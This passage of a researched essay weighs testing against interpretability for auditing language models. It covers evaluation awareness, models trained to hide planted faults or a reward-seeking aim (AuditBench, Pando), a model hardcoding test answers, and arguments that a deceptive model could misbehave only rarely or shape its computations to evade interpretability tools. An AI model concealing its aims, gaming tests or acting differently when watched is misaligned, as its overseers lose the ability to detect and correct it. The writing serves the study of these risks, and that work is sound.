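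The researchers traced the gap to what the models inferred the test was measuring. Models that correctly inferred they should respect warnings succeeded 61 per cent of the time. Those that inferred they should resist malicious instructions planted by an outsider succeeded only 23 per cent of the time, presumably because they mistook the warning for one of those instructions. The test and real cases matched only roughly, and the harder cases may also have been easier to misread. If the explanation is right, though, q can be higher than p, and testers can't assume that the true rate of misbehaviour is worse than the observed rate.

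Some evaluators have already withheld judgement. Anthropic declined to report full results from one set of extreme scenarios because Claude Haiku 4.5 so often said they were tests, according to a passage from the model's system card that Simon Willison reproduced. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* reports that in 2026 Apollo gave evaluation awareness as one reason it couldn't properly assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6, meaning whether the model would behave as its makers intend.

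### More realistic tests

Someone who shares LeCun's view can reply that these were poor tests and that companies should make better ones. Better tests worked for Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software recognised the official emissions test and cut pollution only during it. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads, without having to read the software.

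AI companies are trying to do the same. Anthropic filtered out some of the less plausible situations in its audits of Sonnet 4.5. Without this filter, the model's scores for evaluation awareness would have been about 25 per cent higher. According to Business Standard, the company now bases some scenarios on records of real internal work and gives the model realistic computer systems. Anthropic doesn't consider this enough, and intends to keep other arguments for its models' safety alongside the tests.

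A language model reads everything in its test, so it can detect testing more easily than a car on the road can detect that its exhaust is being measured. Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that inconsistent results from simulated tools can reveal a simulation, even one built from real conversations. OpenAI also found that a new generation of models may recognize a test as artificial even if the previous generation took it for real. Testers would have to keep improving their scenarios as models improve, and they might not notice when models had started to recognize the tests.

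Some situations are also hard to stage. Records of ordinary programming contain plenty of chances to ignore a warning but few in which an agent could cause a disaster, and nobody will stage a real disaster as a test. *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card and alignment*, a discussion of the card, includes the argument that in some tests the model sees nothing it couldn't also see in real use, so it can't know it is being tested, and its good behaviour should carry over to real use. A reader objected that a model with hidden aims would do best to misbehave only very rarely, when it was very confident, so it would also behave well when it couldn't tell whether it was being tested.

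Companies can also monitor models in real use, but that may be too late to prevent harm. Interpretability is another option. In the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, researchers suppressed the model's recognition that it was being tested and watched what changed. But the scenarios were still artificial. Anthropic wrote that even a perfect understanding of a model's behaviour in contrived tests probably wouldn't be enough, and that researchers also need to see it act normally in realistic versions of the most dangerous situations in which people will use it.

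## Whether interpretability finds what tests miss

The pneumonia case can't show how much reading a model adds to testing it, because there was no control group. Caruana's team gave up the network after reading a suspicious rule, but nobody gave the same network to a second team that could only test it. Researchers can now make that comparison with language models. They plant a fault for others to find, as in the auditing game that Olah's team played, but they also compare investigators who can look inside the model with investigators who can't.

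### Planting a fault

First the researchers choose a fault, such as praising everything that employees of one company write. They train an ordinary language model further until it shows the fault, and check that the original model doesn't. The altered model's answers often reveal the fault when someone asks about it, which would make the exercise too easy, so the researchers usually also train it to deny the fault. They then give it to investigators who don't know what the fault is. Some investigators can only talk to the model, and others can also examine its internal activity. The researchers compare the investigators' guesses with the fault they planted. Researchers call the altered model a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people.

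Anthropic ran the best-known exercise of this kind, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025). Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model a general aim instead of a single habit. Companies often train language models using a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of a human judge and has biases of its own. Marks and colleagues invented 52 such biases, for example that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, and trained a model on fictional documents describing them. They then trained it to exploit most, but not all, of these biases. The model also exploited some that it had seen only in the documents, which suggested that it had learned to aim for whatever reward models score highly. Further training taught it to conceal this aim.

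*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an investigation by four teams. Three could examine the model's internal activity and search its training data, and all three found its objective. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find it. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, questioned the model, and searched the training data.

This result supports Caruana less clearly than it appears to, because the fourth team lacked both the training data and access to the network's internals. The data contained the documents about the biases, so anyone who thought of searching it for "reward model" could more or less read the answer. A team with the data but no access to the internals might have succeeded too. Four teams is also a very small sample. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there would be a one-in-four chance that it was the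 team with the least access.

### Two ways of reading a network

At each word, the activity in one layer of a language model is a list of several thousand numbers, x, and a single one of these numbers seldom means anything to a person. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of many thousands of patterns, d₁, d₂ and so on, and approximates the activity as a weighted sum of them:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

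Here b is a constant, and nearly all the amounts a₁, a₂, … are zero at any one word. Training rewards a close approximation and penalises using many patterns at once. Researchers then read the passages where a pattern is strongest and label it, for example as "criticism of government". These labelled patterns are the features that researchers suppressed in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A probe is simpler. Researchers collect passages with and without some property, then fit weights w so that the score w·x + c is high for the first group and low for the second. They can test the probe on held-out passages, as they would any other classifier.

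Training a probe requires knowing what to look for. A researcher who suspects that a network treats asthma as protective can build a probe for asthma, but a sparse autoencoder might reveal the asthma pattern to someone who had never thought of it. Much of the hope of finding unsuspected faults has therefore rested on sparse autoencoders. But people can mislabel the patterns an autoencoder finds, and those patterns may not include the concept that matters. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known and found that they recovered only 9 per cent of those features.

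### Fifty-six altered models

Human teams are hard to recruit, and they can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI investigator and planted 14 faults in Llama 3.3 70B. One altered model deferred to users who were wrong, another favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another invented citations.

They planted each fault in four ways, which made 56 models. Half of the models learned their fault from conversations that displayed it, and half from 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, either with only example answers that gave nothing away or with those examples plus penalties for confessing.

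The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the altered model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each audit, which counted as a success if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated every combination of model and tool 16 times.

With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of audits. The three best tools all worked without examining the altered model's internals, and each used another AI system to write varied prompts for that model. One tool had the model continue raw text, with no sign that it was in a conversation, and raised success to 58.0 per cent. Another had it write the user's next message instead of its own, a technique that Marks and colleagues had introduced, and reached 53.2 per cent. The third supplied the first words of the model's answer and let it continue,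 and reached 51.6 per cent.

Tools that used the network's internal activity did worse. On the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and had the same mild training. After the tougher training, they lowered success by three to four percentage points. The worst tool was honesty steering, which adds to the network's activity a pattern associated with honest answers. It cut success to 22.3 per cent because the steered models confessed to faults they didn't have and the investigator wasted time on them.

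A few audits went much as Caruana would have predicted. One altered model was sceptical of proposed laws on AI, and the investigator discovered this in only one of 16 audits by chatting with the model. It succeeded in eight with a sparse autoencoder, because features about AI governance and criticism of government prompted it to ask about particular laws. But two of the outside tools led it to the scepticism in 15 of 16.

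Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and no internal tool helped to expose it. But when the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator followed this up and found the fault in 14 or 15 of 16 audits.

Sometimes the investigator had the right evidence but didn't recognize what it meant. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder showed features about competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. The people who priced apartments had similarly overlooked a model's mistake that was in front of them. A more capable investigator might get more out of the same tools, so Haiku 4.5's limitations may explain part of the poor result.

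The outside methods that performed best also differ greatly from the held-out tests of 2017, because they search for cases nobody has thought of. LeCun could fairly count such a search as part of careful testing. If he does, AuditBench supports his side, but it doesn't support a company that reports only an accuracy figure.

### Models that explain themselves badly

If a model will describe its own rule, an investigator can ask for it instead of looking inside the model. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, suspected that earlier studies had credited tools for looking inside models with discoveries that came from better questioning. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named facts. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of them. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third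 learned no explanation, and a third gave a confident explanation based on facts the rule didn't use.

An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with one additional kind of information, and predicted the model's decisions on 90 other cases. The table gives the percentage the investigator predicted correctly.

| Further information | Truthful explanation | No explanation learned | False explanation |
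|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |

Relevance patching works backwards through the network to estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the answer. It was the best of the internal tools, and it also beat asking the model when the model couldn't or didn't give a truthful explanation. Its accuracy gain of about four points is roughly four more correct predictions in 90. It helped more with naming the facts that the rule used, raising the investigator from 62 to 78 out of 100 on a score that rewards right facts and penalises wrong ones. An AI agent then spent about 25 hours trying 78 variations and gained only another point or two of accuracy.

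Zhong and colleagues also found a likely reason the other tools failed. Those tools mostly detected which fact the network was reading, while relevance patching detected whether the fact affected the decision. Finding "asthma" in a network shows that the network represents asthma, but not that asthma makes it more likely to recommend sending someone home.

This experiment is the closest of these to the pneumonia problem, because the inputs are named facts and the rule is hidden. But it leaves out the most obvious rival method, which is to change one fact at a time and watch the decision. The investigator couldn't choose the ten cases, a limitation that Zhong and colleagues acknowledge. Changing the facts would reveal much of what relevance patching does, without looking inside the model. The pneumonia team could have done the same by switching asthma on and off in the patients' records.

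### DeepMind's practical test

Researchers at Google DeepMind applied LeCun's standard of performance to interpretability itself. They had worked extensively on sparse autoencoders, and in a March 2025 update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues asked whether these could do a useful job better than simpler methods.

The classifiers had to detect harmful requests to a language model, including disguised ones. The researchers trained them on 4,046 examples. They hid some harmful requests inside jailbreaks, which are texts designed to make a model drop its restrictions. They also made harmless requests look harmful, for example by asking only how many words a nasty passage contained. The main test used 3,850 examples from other collections, with new disguises, so it measured performance under distribution shift.

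They expected sparse autoencoders to do well there. An ordinary probe can use all of the network's activity, so it can pick up accidental differences between the two sets of training examples. A classifier limited to a few meaningful features should rely on what makes a request harmful, and so keep working when the disguises change.

Instead, the ordinary probe did better on the new data, with an AUC of about 0.999, compared with 1.0 on familiar data. No single autoencoder feature was enough to classify even the training examples. A classifier using about 20 features was almost perfect on familiar data but distinctly worse on the new data. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half of the gap. The gap existed partly because the autoencoder's approximation loses information. A probe given the approximation instead of the original activity scored 0.04 to 0.05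 lower on the new data.

Sparse autoencoders did help in one way. While preparing the data, the researchers looked at the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests and found one for question marks, because only the harmless collection contained questions. Nobody had planted this difference. A classifier that relied on it would have scored well on a held-out test from the same collections, just as the asthma rule did on the hospital records. The researchers removed the difference, so sparse autoencoders contributed something to the probe's excellent score, even though the probe outperformed them. The researchers weren't sure they would have noticed the problem otherwise, although *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports that simpler methods did about as well at spotting such accidental differences.

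After their experiment, Smith and colleagues gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, partly because other groups had also had disappointing results. They applied LeCun's standard but didn't reach his conclusion, because a probe also reads a network's internals. The experiment compared two ways of reading those internals, so it doesn't settle whether either is better than judging a request from its text alone.

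In December 2025 the team turned this experience into a general policy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They wrote that during 2024 they had judged autoencoders by how closely they reproduced a network's activity and how few features they used, which taught them little about whether the tools were useful. They recommend choosing a task on which success would be real evidence of progress, and starting with the simplest method, such as asking the model or training a probe. One of their examples is the game Marks and colleagues devised, which shows that a task can reward understanding and still have a right answer. They also warn that researchers can tailor their methods too closely to a practice task. For example, a lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" might pass every test but miss real deception.

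Some researchers think this gives up too much. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the goal of fully understanding networks, and cites the work on weight-sparse transformers as progress towards it. It argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that interpretability takes a lot of resources, and that if researchers always compare it with less demanding methods that don't look inside the network, only the work that wins the comparison will survive, whether or not it improves understanding. LeCun expected theory to follow useful inventions, but on this view it never will if every step has to be useful in its own right. Still, the DeepMind team had spent a year without such comparisons and was unsure afterwards what it had learned.

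### How reliable an audit could be

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, had already questioned the argument, made by Amodei among others, that examining a deceptive model's internals is a more reliable check than relying on what it says. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025), he agreed that outside tests are weak but thought people were holding interpretability to a lower standard. Interpretability tools miss things. Networks seem to contain a long tail of messy special rules as well as clean structure, and a clever model might learn to arrange its computations so that the tools can't read them.

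His most important point was that failing to find deception is poor evidence that there is none. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model has a hidden aim, and that an audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds 58 per cent of hidden aims, as the best tool in AuditBench did, a clean result lowers the chance to about 4.5 per cent. If it finds 22 per cent, the average across tools for the hardest models in AuditBench, the chance falls only to about 8 per cent, which gives a company that would refuse to release the model at 10 per cent little reason to change its mind.

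Nanda wanted to keep interpretability as one layer of defence among several. How much a layer adds depends on whether it misses the same faults as the others. Suppose outside tests find 60 per cent of faults and internal tools find 40 per cent. If they miss faults independently, together they miss 24 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for the outside tests alone. If the internal tools find only faults that the outside tests also find, they add nothing.

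Readers of the post mostly agreed with him, but one suggested that if people understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hidden in the rest. Another replied that existing explanations account for no more than 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny parts they describe. Nanda added that much could be hidden in the details of an apparent explanation.

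Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott criticized the field more broadly the same month in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an article for AI Frontiers. They argued that language models are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following each molecule. A large model takes up terabytes, so a paragraph short enough for a person to hold in mind would leave out the unusual cases, where the danger often lies. They also pointed to disappointing results, such as saliency maps that in some cases barely changed when researchers replaced parts of a trained network with random numbers. At DeepMind, tracing how one large model did a single task took months, and the explanation worked less well after a slight change in the format of the questions.

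The compression argument is strong against the hope of understanding a whole model, but an auditor may need to find only one thing. The additive model of the pneumonia patients had 56 terms, and one was enough to alarm the doctors. Hendrycks and Hiscott also call the returns "roughly nonexistent" without accounting for the game Marks and colleagues had published two months earlier, where internal tools helped at least some of the winners. Hendrycks and Hiscott still recommend looking inside models, by studying patterns of activity across many units at once. Probes and steering do roughly that, so in practice the two are closer to the DeepMind team than their title suggests.

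Nanda had once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely. By July 2025, according to Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with him, he thought that identifying 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time should help people cope, provided they had other methods to cover what was missed.

### Before a release

AI companies have begun to use interpretability tools on models they are about to release, chiefly to decide how far they can trust their own tests. The work on Sonnet 4.5 was an early case. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* presents it as a success for partial understanding. The paper notes that the best method used a pattern taken from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and that sparse autoencoders did not do better.

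Anthropic's 2026 system cards for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 describe similar checks for signs that the models recognised tests. In these cases the internal evidence gave people reasons to discount a good test result, but the company still released all three models, and outsiders can't tell how much the evidence counted in the decision.

Evidence from interpretability may not persuade people on its own. A reader of Nanda's post doubted that anyone could convince others that a model is deceptive without showing it misbehave. Executives facing an expensive delay will probably want to see the misbehaviour, whereas Caruana's colleagues could show doctors a rule in plain words.

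### Planted and natural faults

The main weakness of all the controlled comparisons is that researchers planted the fault, usually in a short burst of training on one subject, which can leave obvious traces. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and others, who found that simple comparisons of a network's activity before and after such training can reveal the subject. A fault that builds up gradually from millions of ordinary examples may be spread much more thinly. If so, tests with planted faults overstate how well internal tools work.

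Other differences between altered and released models could make internal tools look worse than they are. Another reader of Nanda's post pointed out that companies put far more effort into making a released model sound friendly and harmless than researchers do with their altered models. Questioning may therefore work well on an altered model but badly on a released one, where internal activity could be the more reliable guide. The AuditBench results don't obviously fit this, since training models harder not to confess made the internal tools less effective too, though that training was brief compared with a company's.

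Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, measured how much the method of planting matters. (Bau also wrote *In Code We Trust?* after the 2017 conference.) They found that Pando's models had lost some ability to hold a conversation, and that the models' written reasoning no longer resembled the original model's. They retrained 80 of the models by another method. The logit lens, a tool that reads off the words a network would produce if it stopped partway through, improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Damage to the models may therefore partly explain Pando's poor result for this tool.

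They also planted faults that would have interested Caruana. Their medical models were quicker to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, to choose aggressive treatment for the young, or to give low doses to Asian patients. An AI investigator audited 163 versions and did best at finding the racial bias and worst at finding the age bias. When it could only question a model, its success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often that model mentioned the patient's race, sex or age in its written reasoning. All three internal tools helped with the racial bias, but honesty steering made the investigator slightly worse at finding the age bias.

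*Verbalizable representations form a global workspace in language models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) introduced one of those tools, the Jacobian lens. It translates activity in the middle of a network into words which that activity makes the model more likely to produce later. In one racially biased model, the lens showed "minimal" and "minimizing" beside "Asian". This is about as close as anyone has come to reading something like the asthma rule directly from a language model. In another version with the same bias but less medical knowledge, the lens showed only the reference to Asian patients.

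Wang and colleagues found that more realistic models were sometimes easier to read and sometimes harder, which makes the difference hard to correct for. Among versions with the racial bias, the lens showed more relevant words in those that had kept more of their medical ability, but among versions with the bias about women, it showed fewer in those that had kept more of their ability to converse. These are correlations, so something else about the training may be responsible.

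AuditBench also differs from a real audit in its scoring. Every altered model had a fault, and the investigator always made ten guesses, so nine wrong guesses didn't lower its score. An auditor at an AI company doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and her colleagues will soon ignore her reports if she lists ten faults for every model.

Instead of planting faults, researchers could use ones that companies discover after a release. They could give the old model to investigators who haven't heard about the problem, some with internal tools and some without. But people would mostly have discovered those faults by watching the model misbehave, so the collection would favour methods that only examine behaviour. It would contain few faults of the kind Caruana worried about most, which nobody has noticed because the model still performs well.
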